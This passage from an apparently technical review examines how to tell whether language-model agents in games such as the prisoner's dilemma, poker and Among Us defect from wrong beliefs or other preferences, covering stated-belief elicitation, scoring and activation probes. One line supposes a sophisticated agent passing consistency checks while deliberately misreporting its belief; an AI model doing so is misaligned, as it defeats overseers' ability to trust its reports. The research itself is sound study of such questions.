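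The estimated values are the weak part of this result. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The experimenters also fitted the values separately to the moves made in each condition. Values that explain an agent's moves better will tend to make those moves look more consistent, so part of the fall in *R* may reflect a better fit. A unit of value also may not mean the same thing in both conditions. The fall persisted when the experimenters changed how strongly the assumed choices depended on the values, but that does not address either problem.

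Three failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the experimenters asked about the same grid separately. It is therefore unlikely that the model misjudged the wall or preferred to walk into it. However, the answers came from a separate run, so the model may not have used this information in its original decision. Three cases also do not show how common such failures are. For evidence from games between agents, an investigator has to turn to experiments that change a belief and observe the behaviour, which a later section describes.

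### Why beliefs and preferences are hard to infer together

In the prisoner's dilemma example, *R* used the points in the payoff table as the agent's values. But the agent may care about something else. Suppose it also wants to beat its counterpart, and subtracts *k* points from its own score for every point the counterpart earns. With the same two policies, it prefers to defect whenever *k* is greater than (11*p* − 3)/(11*p* + 12). A *k* of 0.15 is enough at *p* = 0.5, and a *k* of 0.28 is enough at *p* = 0.8. Even an agent certain it faces tit for tat will defect if *k* is 0.35 or more.

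Constant defection thus fits a range of agents, from a selfish one with a low *p* to a competitive one with a high *p*. For an agent with *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.3, the belief-action gap is 1.93 when measured in points but zero when measured by what the agent values. An investigator who assumed the agent only wanted points would wrongly conclude that it had failed to act on its belief.

Short-sightedness can also cause defection, since an agent that considers only the current round defects whatever it believes about the other player. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn that limited planning can look like selfishness, and that cooperation may come from concern for the other player, reciprocity or a wrong belief about that player.

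This problem is well known from attempts to learn what people want by watching them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about how the agent plans. Any behaviour looks perfectly rational if one assumes that the agent wanted to do whatever it did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it fits the data perfectly without explaining the behaviour.

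More data of the same kind may not help much. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies a model in which an agent tends to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The agent's choices depend on its beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other. In simulations, the data showed clearly how consistently the agent pursued expected utility but could barely separate its beliefs from its utilities. Adding gambles with known odds should separate them in principle, because the agent's beliefs don't affect those choices. But at realistic sample sizes, this narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% compared with adding the same number of ordinary choices.

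A diagnosis is more likely to succeed if the method has a good model of how beliefs affect choices. In a computational example, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) recovered the same goal from two people whose choices differed because they had different beliefs about how a robot could best achieve it. When the evidence fits several explanations, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) keeps the full range of plausible ones. It makes sense for a diagnosis to do the same, especially one based on a few moves.

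### Holding one of them fixed

An investigator can make progress by holding either the agent's preference or its belief fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve by assuming that the players want to win. Experimenters can similarly try to fix a language model's preference by telling it to maximize its own points, but they should check that it follows the instruction.

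Abels and colleagues tested such instructions on three models in three social dilemmas. They described a set of priorities to each model, estimated its preferences from its choices, and compared the estimates with the description. To rule out wrong beliefs about the partner as a cause, they told the model exactly what rule its partner would follow. Their estimates also allowed for short planning horizons, discounting of later rounds, a habit of repeating moves and random errors. Instructions to care only about money worked well, with an average estimated weight on money of 0.98 out of 1. Instructions to care only about the environment gave an estimated weight on the environment of 0.99 in one game but only 0.42 in another.

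Testing a model's preferences outside the game is less reliable. Without any instructions, the same models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in standard preference tests, but their choices in every game implied almost no concern for the partner's payoff. An investigator who relied on the tests might mistake self-interest for a failure to act on a belief.

Another way to separate a wrong belief from other causes is to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) showed models 500 cases in each of three areas, including Werewolf, a game where players try to identify who has a hidden hostile role. For each case, they asked 16 questions that called for probabilities or decisions, and tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict the answers. It predicted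 them well for the most capable models.

They also presented the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as the costs of two kinds of error, and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compared, changed its decision close to the intended threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. A weaker agent that defects may therefore hold a reasonable belief but apply a different threshold from the one the payoffs imply. These were one-off decisions, so the results may not carry over to long games.

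In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of another round, *d*, can serve as the stake. When *d* is greater than 0.5, a selfish agent does best by cooperating if *p* is at least (1 − *d*)/(3*d* − 1). This threshold is 0.50 at a 60% chance, 0.27 at 70% and 0.06 at 90%. A selfish agent that defects at 60% and cooperates at 70% therefore behaves as if its *p* lies between 0.27 and 0.50. But a competitive agent with *k* = 0.3 that is certain it faces tit for tat would also switch between 60% and 70%. To separate them, the investigator can set the chance to 60% and tell both agents that the counterpart plays tit for tat. If they believe this, the selfish agent will cooperate and the competitive one will still defect.

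When preferences remain unknown, an investigator can still test whether a stated belief could have produced the agent's actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derive two conditions that hold for a wide class of roughly rational agents, whatever they value:

- Once the stated probability is known, the agent's action should reveal nothing more about the truth. If an agent says "30% tit for tat" in many games, but defects mainly in those where the counterpart really is a constant defector, it has information that its answer leaves out.
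- As the stated probability of a state rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more in that state.

Yamin and colleagues tried both conditions on four medical diagnosis tasks with four model set-ups. All 16 combinations of task and set-up failed the first condition, though often only slightly. Adding the agent's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 15% for Llama-4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others. The second condition clearly held in 9 combinations and clearly failed in one. An agent that meets both conditions may still not hold the belief it states, because meeting them shows only that a roughly rational agent with that belief could have acted the same way. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could meet both while deliberately misreporting its belief.

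### Matching the remedy to the cause

Better information helps an agent with a wrong or uncertain belief, but it won't persuade an agent that knows its counterpart and wants to exploit it to cooperate, though changing the incentives might. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas and scored the results from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated). With no added mechanism, the models averaged 0.07. Contracts, which let agents agree on payments that depend on their actions, raised the average to 0.80. A mediator that could choose on the agents' behalf raised it to 0.70, and repeating the game with the same partner raised it to 0.59.

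Information about past behaviour helped less. When partners changed every round but each model could see its new partner's recent moves, the average was 0.32. Adding the history of that partner's earlier partners lowered it to 0.23. In these games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players. More history may therefore leave a model uncertain about its partner. After applying a remedy, the investigator should read the model's belief again as well as count its cooperative moves.

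The table below assumes that the counterpart plays tit for tat and that cooperation would have paid in points.

| Cause of the defection | Expected pattern in the readouts | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Low *p* despite good evidence for tit for tat; *R* near zero | Supply or highlight the missed evidence, then check that *p* rises |
| Justified but uncertain belief | Low *p* that fits the evidence and proves accurate over many games; *R* near zero; *I* highest close to the threshold | Give the agents a cheap way to test or verify each other, or a longer interaction so that cooperation pays at a lower *p* |
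| Preference for exploiting the counterpart | High *p*; *R* large in points but near zero by the agent's own values; defection continues after the agent learns the counterpart's rule | Change the incentives with contracts or a mediator, or change the agent's instructions or training |
| Right belief that does not govern the action | High *p*; *R* large both in points and by the agent's own values | Have the agent reason before acting and compare the long-run payoffs of its options; if that fails, retrain it |

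## Asking agents what they believe about each other

Most of the causes in the table above depend on *p*, the probability the agent assigns to its counterpart playing tit for tat. The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the agent. This works with any model that produces text, including commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see, and an investigator can ask about an old game by replaying its saved prompts. However, the answer can depend on how and when the investigator asks, and an agent may answer accurately about one hidden fact but not another.

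### When and how to ask

A language model generates each word from everything before it, so stating a belief can change the action it chooses later in the same response. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, avoided this by asking for the belief in a separate call, after the model had chosen its action. The second prompt gave the model the same game state and memory but left out the chosen action, so the model could not tailor its answer to justify what it had done. However, the two calls may produce different beliefs, so a mismatch between the stated belief and the action does not prove that the agent ignored its belief when it acted.

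Asking agents for their beliefs before and after an event can show how the event changed those beliefs. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, studied Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to identify hidden impostors who are killing them. The players hold meetings to discuss whom to eject, and Mirakhor asked for their beliefs before and after each discussion. When copies of the same model played each other, impostors won about a quarter of the games. Yet for all 21 models, the crewmates on average suspected the impostor more after the discussion than before. The impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, so judging them by win rate alone would have overstated their skill at deception.

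Agents can also keep a running record of their beliefs. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had poker-playing agents keep a profile of each opponent, with scores on a fixed list of traits, a short description and a reason for the latest change. The agents updated these profiles as they played and saw them before every decision. An investigator can use the record to trace how a belief developed, but the record also becomes part of the information the agent acts on.

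A numerical probability is the easiest answer to score. The question should match what is hidden. Probabilities for a counterpart's possible strategies should add up to 1, but if there may be several impostors, each player needs a separate probability. Another option is a forced choice, as when Mirakhor asked whether a given player was the impostor and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word. This was possible only for the 11 open-weight models, because the commercial services did not return those probabilities.

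Free text can reveal a belief that the investigator did not think to ask about, but someone has to interpret it. Wang and colleagues used language models as judges and found them more reliable at sorting or ranking explanations than at giving absolute scores.

### Scoring the answer

Suppose an agent's counterpart plays tit for tat, but both have been defecting for a long time. An investigator asks the agent what strategy its counterpart is playing, and it assigns a probability of 0.2 to tit for tat and 0.8 to always defect. The investigator can compare this answer with the counterpart's actual strategy or with what the agent should have believed given its evidence. If both strategies were equally likely at first and the agent has seen only mutual defection, which fits either one, it should still assign each a probability of 0.5.

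Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent would have to move to match the correct distribution. If *b*(*x*) is the probability stated for possibility *x* and *t*(*x*) is the correct one, it is

½ × the sum over all *x* of |*b*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)|

In the example, the agent's answer is 0.8 from the actual strategy and 0.3 from the justified belief. The second distance is how far the answer departs from the agent's evidence, so it is the better measure of faulty reasoning.

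Kingston and colleagues chose this distance over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative that becomes infinite if an agent assigns positive probability to an impossible state or zero probability to a possible one. Their models made such mistakes. In Leduc poker, the deck has two cards of each rank, so if the model holds one and the other lies face up, the opponent cannot have that rank. The prompt explained this, but the models still sometimes gave the rank a positive probability.

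Squared error is the other common score. For a yes-or-no question it is (*b* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If the experimenter knows the exact probability *q* of an event, (*b* − *q*)² measures the error directly. Scoring the same answer against the outcome gives a higher expected error:

E[(*b* − *y*)²] = (*b* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.5, even a perfect answer has an expected squared error of 0.25 when scored against the outcome. Squared errors from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies scored answers against the same kind of ground truth.

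An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 should be true. To compute a calibration error, researchers group answers with similar probabilities, measure the gap between the average answer and the actual frequency in each group, and average those gaps. But a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to distinguish true statements from false ones. If 30% of players are impostors, an agent that gives every player a 0.3 probability of being an impostor is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help identify the impostors.

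Investigators should therefore report the score of a constant guess alongside every agent's score. The guess might be 0.5, the base rate or the probability the agent should have started with. A stated belief that scores worse than such a guess may still contain some information, but investigators should not treat its numerical value as accurate.

### An opponent with a known belief

To check what a model believes about another agent's belief, an experimenter needs to know what the other agent actually believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used simulated opponents in a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the model chooses each action. More sophisticated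 ones treat the model as a learner too, and estimate what it has learned about them. Because the opponents are programs, the experimenters could read exactly what each one expected the model to do and the probability that the opponent would choose each action.

GPT-5.4 saw the moves from 24 recorded ten-round matches without being told what kind of opponent it faced. The model then estimated the opponent's expectation and its next move. Over 216 decisions, the mean squared error of its belief reports was 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for always answering 50%. In root-mean-square terms, the opponent's true expectation was about 11 percentage points from 50%, while GPT-5.4's estimate was about 16 points from the truth.

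The reports could still have contained information. If the opponent's true expectation is 60%, a report of 80% is on the correct side of 50% but has four times the squared error of a constant 50%. Only the side matters for choosing an action in this game, because every forecast of the opponent's move on the same side of 50% has the same best response. A constant 50% can therefore be more accurate than the reports without helping the player choose an action.

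GPT-5.4 scored poorly because it had trouble inferring the opponent's state from the moves alone, not because it couldn't do the calculations. Given the opponents' exact rules, it calculated the probability of their next action to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Some of its uncertainty about the opponent's state may have been unavoidable, because a short history can fit several kinds of opponent. But the histories did contain usable information. A predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's next move from the same histories with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, although the predictor had also learned from its training what such opponents are like. When the experimenters supplied the correct belief, GPT-5.4 used it well, as a later section describes.

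### An opponent with a hidden card

Kingston and colleagues asked three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters about hidden facts such as an opponent's card or die. The models played five small games, including two simple forms of poker. The researchers compared the models' stated beliefs with the equilibrium posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. For example, if such an opponent bets mainly with strong cards, a bet should make a strong card seem more likely.

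The table gives the average total variation distance from that posterior, so lower is better. The first three rows cover all decisions, and the last three leave out each player's first decision in a hand.

| Belief | Qwen2.5-14B | OLMo-2-13B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model, all decisions | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
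| Starting belief, never updated | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Stated by the model, later decisions | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.511 | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| Starting belief, never updated | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |

Overall, the models would have scored better by keeping the starting belief throughout, largely because that belief is exactly right at the first decision, where the models made avoidable errors. The models gained little from watching their opponents. At later decisions, Qwen did somewhat better than a player that never updates its beliefs, and the other two did about the same as that player.

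The reference is fully correct for only one of the four opponents, the one that played the equilibrium strategy. Another opponent always bet, so a model that recognized this would correctly learn nothing from a bet, but the score would count its answer as an error. The investigator should therefore compute the justified belief for the counterpart the agent met, or for the mix of counterparts it had reason to expect.

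Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each action was a best response to the stated belief. On average, the models put 39% to 53% of their probability on such an action, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. Some agreement was coincidental, because in certain games a model took the same action regardless of what it saw. In the settings where a model's actions mostly responded to the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but 4 points below chance for OLMo. An investigator who didn't know the chance level could easily mistake OLMo's overall 39% for evidence that it was following its beliefs.

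### A player with a hidden role

The Among Us results seem more favourable. Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families in 8,718 games, some between copies of one model and some between different models. In the games between different models, the calibration error of the crewmates' stated beliefs was only 0.005 to 0.018. Mirakhor concludes that the stated probabilities faithfully represent what the models believe.

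However, the data behind this conclusion look wrong. Only 2% to 6% of the players the crewmates were asked about were impostors, whereas the rules imply about 20% or more. The squared errors listed alongside the calibration scores are 0.012 to 0.033, but elsewhere the thesis gives about 0.19 for crewmates' beliefs, both within and across model families. With so few impostors, an agent that always answered zero would also have a calibration error of only 0.02 to 0.06. The near-perfect calibration is therefore weak evidence that the agents' beliefs were well informed.

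In games between copies of one model, where the share of impostors was a plausible 27% to 31%, the calibration error was 0.106 for stated beliefs and 0.273 for the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Chance is unlikely to explain such large errors in the combined data, although Mirakhor attributes the higher errors to smaller samples for each model. The open-weight models alone made almost 79,000 predictions in these games.

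Squared error shows more clearly what the crewmates knew. In the easier games, which had one impostor, their stated beliefs were informative. Their average error was 0.12 to 0.13, while guessing the base rate for everyone would give roughly 0.16 to 0.18. In the harder games, which had two impostors, their stated beliefs were on average no better than guessing the base rate, with an error of 0.22 to 0.25 compared with 0.22 to 0.23.

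The probabilities of "yes" and "no" were a less accurate readout here than the number a model writes out, even though they may seem closer to what it really believes. Xie and colleagues also got poor results from next-word probabilities. They estimated Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts from the relative probabilities of the tokens "0" and "1", and the error was 0.168, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess, though the test used only six matches.

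### Why the results differ

| | Hide-and-seek | Card, dice and board games | Among Us, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent estimates | What the opponent expects it to do | The opponent's card or other hidden state | Which players are impostors |
| What counts as the truth | The simulated opponent's exact belief | The equilibrium posterior | The players' actual roles |
| Score | Squared error | Total variation distance | Squared error |
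| Agents' average error | 0.027 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.13 with one impostor, 0.22 to 0.25 with two |
| Error of a simple guess | 0.013 (always 50%) | 0.17 to 0.18 (never updating) | About 0.16 to 0.18 with one impostor, 0.22 to 0.23 with two (base rate) |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how they scored agents' beliefs. The favourable result on Among Us is based on calibration, which a constant guess can satisfy, while the other two studies measured distance from a computed belief. Compared with a simple guess, agents clearly do better only in the one-impostor games.

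It also matters what the agent is asked to infer. A role in Among Us stays the same throughout the game, and players can witness a killing or catch someone in a false alibi. The simulator also checked claims about where players had been and flagged lies to the listeners. In hide-and-seek, the opponent's expectation changes every round, and the model can infer it only from the moves. A counterpart's strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma falls between these cases because it is fixed but can be inferred only from moves, some of which reveal nothing about it.

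Differences between models affect the results, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.4 took part in both the hide-and-seek and the Among Us experiments. When copies of one model played Among Us, calibration error ranged from 0.017 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.182 for Llama-3.1-8B. All these models are now behind the best available, so newer ones may report their beliefs more accurately.

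An investigator should not assume that a model's accuracy in one game carries over to another. Before relying on the model's answers about an unknown counterpart, the investigator can have it play the same game against programs with known strategies, ask it the same question, and check that its answers are more accurate than always guessing the same thing.

### Whether asking creates the belief

An agent may form a belief only because someone asks for it. Xie and colleagues showed that questions can at least change how a model plays. In one version of hide-and-seek, the model had to name the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and state the best reply before acting. Games lasted 50 rounds, with scores between −50 and 50. The questions raised GPT-5.4's average score as a hider by 9 points against the most sophisticated opponent it faced. Against an opponent that repeats winning moves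 and changes losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B's average dropped by 27 points as a seeker and 32 as a hider. The Qwen prompts also differed in other ways, so the questions may not account for the whole drop.

Asking about beliefs in a separate call keeps the question from influencing the agent's action, but the model may then work out a belief it never formed when it chose that action. The belief prompt in Kingston and colleagues explained in three steps how to update beliefs, so the answers partly measured how well the models followed instructions.

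This limits what a correct answer can show. If an agent defects and then correctly says its counterpart plays tit for tat, it can infer the strategy from the evidence, but it may not have done so before defecting. A wrong answer after such help is more informative, because it suggests the agent would not have worked out the strategy unprompted either. Even then, the agent's activations may contain a more accurate belief than its answer, which is one reason to decode them too.

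An investigator can test whether asking an agent a question changes how it plays by continuing the same saved game with and without the question. Not every question has a large effect. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict only its opponent's next move, the error was 0.064. When they also asked what the opponent expected, the error was 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

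The objection matters less if the agent writes down its beliefs as part of its normal operation. If a deployed agent keeps profiles like those in Wang and colleagues and reads them before acting, they are an input to its decisions, even though they may well create beliefs that the agent would not otherwise have had. Removing the profiles would therefore change the agent being diagnosed.

### Whether the stated belief drives the choice

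An action can match a stated belief without depending on it. In one test by Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B predicted its opponent's move, stated its own best action and then acted. Its final action matched its stated best action in all 2,000 decisions. When it played the seeker, however, its stated best action was the right reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 cases, fewer than random choice would give. An investigator who compared only the stated best action with the final action would have missed that the prediction was not guiding the choice.

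Explanations may also become less reliable as decisions become harder. Wang and colleagues compared poker players' explanations with their actions and with facts such as the odds of winning. Before any shared cards appeared, most explanations were consistent with both. In later stages, more explanations contained contradictions or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision.

Low agreement does not prove that a model ignores its beliefs either. Kingston and colleagues told the models in the belief prompt to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, but the action prompt described no particular opponent. The models may have assumed a different opponent when acting than when stating their beliefs. A fairer test would describe the opponent the same way in both prompts.

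The models might also have acted on a more accurate belief that they never stated. Kingston and colleagues checked this by comparing each action with the best response to the equilibrium posterior. Across all the games, the actions matched that response about as often, relative to chance, as they matched the best response to the stated beliefs, so there was little sign that the models knew more than they said. The results varied between games, and the models could still have held an unstated belief that differed from both the stated belief and the equilibrium posterior.

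An agent's stated belief can be useful evidence even if it doesn't cause the agent's action. If the answer and the action draw on the same information, the answer helps show what information the agent had. To show that the belief causes the action, an investigator has to change the belief and observe what the agent does. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent profiles responded to controlled interventions and influenced the agents' decisions. But those agents read their profiles before every decision, so this result may not extend to a belief that an agent states only when asked.

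## Decoding beliefs from a language model's activations

An agent asked about its counterpart may report less than it knows, or may work out an answer only because it was asked. An investigator can avoid asking by decoding the agent's belief from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The agent plays as usual, and the investigator records the activations just before it chooses a move and estimates the belief from them. This requires access to the activations and many games in which the investigator knows the true answer.

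### Training the probe

Suppose an investigator wants to know what probability a model assigns to its counterpart playing tit for tat. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a hidden variable with a known true value, such as which of five fixed strategies the counterpart follows.
2. Generate many games in which this variable and the moves differ.
3. Give the model the history of each game, ask for its next move, and record the activations at the last token of the prompt. The model computes its move from this token, so any information it uses has to get there.
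4. Train a linear probe on each of several layers, using most of the games.
5. Use a second set of games to choose the best layer and training settings.
6. Test the chosen probe on a third set of games and compare it with simple guesses.

If the variable has several possible values, the probe computes a score for each and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*k*) = exp(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ) / sum over all *j* of exp(*w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

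Here *h* is the list of activations, and each possible value *k* has its own weights *w*ₖ and constant *b*ₖ. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the average of −log P(true value). This penalty, called cross-entropy, is large when the probe gives the true value a low probability.

Sobotka and colleagues used 4,000 repeated matrix games, 2,000 poker hands and 1,168 rounds of a word game. They trained probes on 65% of each set, chose settings on 15% and tested on 20%. They compared each probe with random guessing and with always guessing the most common value in the training data. If 60% of the counterparts play tit for tat, a probe that is right 62% of the time is barely better than always guessing tit for tat.

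An investigator who records several rounds of each game should put all the rounds from a given game in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe may do well on the test by matching games from its training data.

### What to decode, and where

A probe trained on the counterpart's true strategy learns to predict that strategy as accurately as it can from the activations, so its output may be more accurate than the belief the model acts on. For example, if a model always overestimates how likely its counterpart is to defect, the probe could learn to correct for this, and the decoded belief would not show the error the investigator is looking for.

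Researchers can instead train the probe on what an ideal reasoner would believe given the same evidence. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the behaviour of two simulated agents that reacted to each other. Linear probes explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the ideal beliefs about each agent's hidden state, and the beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the activations. However, the networks predicted the agents without playing against them, and the experimenters had an exact model of both agents, which is rarely available outside such experiments.

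The variable should also differ from a prediction of the other agent's next move. After a long run of mutual defection, tit for tat and always defect both defect on the next move, but the agent can restore cooperation only against tit for tat. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) illustrates the problem with sequences generated by processes with hidden states. Linear probes decoded the ideal belief about the hidden state from ordinary language models, and did better than on shuffled or random beliefs. But in one of the processes, the belief and the probabilities of the next symbol were linearly equivalent, so linear probes could not distinguish which one the model represented.

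The best layer to decode from depends on the variable. For Llama 3.1 70B, Sobotka and colleagues tested every tenth layer from 10 to 60. Layer 10 worked best for the probability of each of the opponent's actions, and layer 60 for which of two described types the opponent was. When they traced the opponent's type through the network, decoding accuracy jumped at around layer 30. Predictions of the model's own move improved between layers 35 and 40. This order fits the idea that the model first identifies the opponent and then chooses its move, but it doesn't prove that the move depends on the identification.

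The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. In the grid-world experiment from the section on separating causes, Okcu and colleagues could decode whether the model held the key with 100% accuracy at the end of the prompt, but with 89.5% accuracy at the end of its reasoning. For the door, accuracy fell from 100% to 88.6%. The model may no longer have needed this information after choosing a move. An investigator who recorded only the later activations could take the lower accuracy as a sign that the model never had the information.

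### Story characters with false beliefs

Researchers decoded what models represented about characters in stories before they decoded what game-playing models believed about their opponents. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

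The experimenters followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and gave it two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether Noor would believe it. The labels match if Noor saw the swap and differ if she did not, which lets the experimenters separate her belief from the facts.

The experimenters gave the stories to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and recorded the output of its attention heads at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it. The truth probe worked for many heads. The belief probe did no better than chance for most heads, but it was more than 80% accurate for some in the middle layers.

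A head that encodes only what is in the pitcher can't explain that result. If the two versions are equally common, a probe on that head will be right about Noor's belief when she saw the swap and wrong when she didn't, for an accuracy of 50%. A linear probe also can't compute Noor's belief from separate signals for whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap, so the model must already have combined them to some extent.

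The model's answers were much less accurate than the probes' readings of its activations. When asked to choose between two descriptions of the character's belief, the model was right in only 33% of the stories where that belief was false, while GPT-4 was right in 98%. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, but the result shows that a model can contain usable information about someone's belief and still answer wrongly.

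*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video. In the videos, characters moved between rooms, and closed doors blocked their view. Many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last, distinguished correct from incorrect accounts of what a character had seen and believed. The label "incorrect" covered two kinds of error, taking the wrong character's perspective and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, so a high score does not show that a head encodes only the character's belief.

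### How a network looks up a character's belief

Probes show that the activations contain a belief, but not how the network computes it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces this computation in Llama-3-70B. The model reads stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills the first with beer, Carla fills the second with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The experimenters then ask the model what Carla believes is in the second container.

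The network computes its answer using two "lookbacks". In a lookback, it places a reference next to some information and a copy of that reference at a later token. An attention head can then use the copy to find the information, much as a reader uses a page number from an index.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the network marks the characters and containers by order of appearance. Bob and his container are first, and Carla and hers are second.
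2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" carries the marks of Carla and her container, along with its own mark as the second drink. The word "beer" carries the corresponding marks for Bob.
3. The question mentions Carla and her container, so copies of their marks reach the last token by about layer 34. The network uses them to find the matching drink, but retrieves only the mark "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses this mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

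To test this account, the experimenters copied activations into the original story from a second story with different drinks, where the correct answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied the last token's activations from layers 34 to 52, the answer to the original question changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer, and it did not appear in the second story. This result is expected if these layers contain only the instruction to fetch the first drink. When the experimenters copied activations from after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the network had retrieved the word itself.

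If the story includes a sentence stating that one character can see the other, the network performs another lookback. It marks that sentence, and between layers 24 and 31 it uses the mark to bring information about the observed character to the question. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what that information is.

A probe can therefore fail because it looks for the wrong thing at a given layer. At layer 45, the last token's activations contain a reference to Carla's drink but not yet the drink itself. A probe for "coffee" might find nothing, even though the model goes on to answer correctly. The test also used only simple stories that the model got right, so it doesn't show what goes wrong when a model misjudges a character. The stories also state who did what, while a player usually has to infer its counterpart's strategy from its moves.

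### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

Sobotka and colleagues studied that kind of inference with three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three games:

- In the repeated matrix games, two players each choose action A or B in every round. The payoffs differ from game to game, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know.
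- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and the players then vote on who the chameleon is.

The experimenters decoded five hidden variables and also asked the models about them directly. One of the variables was the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A model can calculate it from the payoffs, so it is not really a belief about a particular opponent.

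| Game | Hidden variable | More accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games | How often the opponent plays each action | Decoded |
| Matrix games before the first round | The Nash equilibrium | Decoded |
| Kuhn poker | An opponent's card | Decoded |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Decoded |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated |

The secret word was an exception because the experimenters used a different readout for it. They judged that predicting the words directly would have required a much more complex probe, so they compared the activations with the model's own embedding of each candidate word (the list of numbers the network uses to represent it). They did not train this readout to be accurate, so the reversal probably reflects a weak readout rather than a belief the model could only express in words.

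The other four results may overstate how much information the models encoded but left out of their stated beliefs. In the matrix games, the probes learned from 2,600 games with known answers, while the models had no such training before stating their beliefs. The models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all the tests. A fairer comparison would let the open-weight models reason and show them some solved examples.

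A control experiment, described in a later section, indicates that the probes were not simply repeating the moves listed in the prompt. The pattern also held in most tests of full-precision Qwen3 models and of versions without instruction training, so it is unlikely to come from the compression used to fit the larger models into memory.

A difference between an agent's decoded and stated beliefs affects the remedy for a cooperation failure. Suppose an agent defects against a counterpart that plays tit for tat and says the counterpart always defects, but a probe on the agent's activations gives tit for tat a probability of 0.8. More evidence about the counterpart may not help, because the agent already has the information and may be failing to use it. Sobotka and colleagues found signs of this by comparing the models' payoffs with those of the best response to the decoded belief and by steering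 the activations, as a later section explains.

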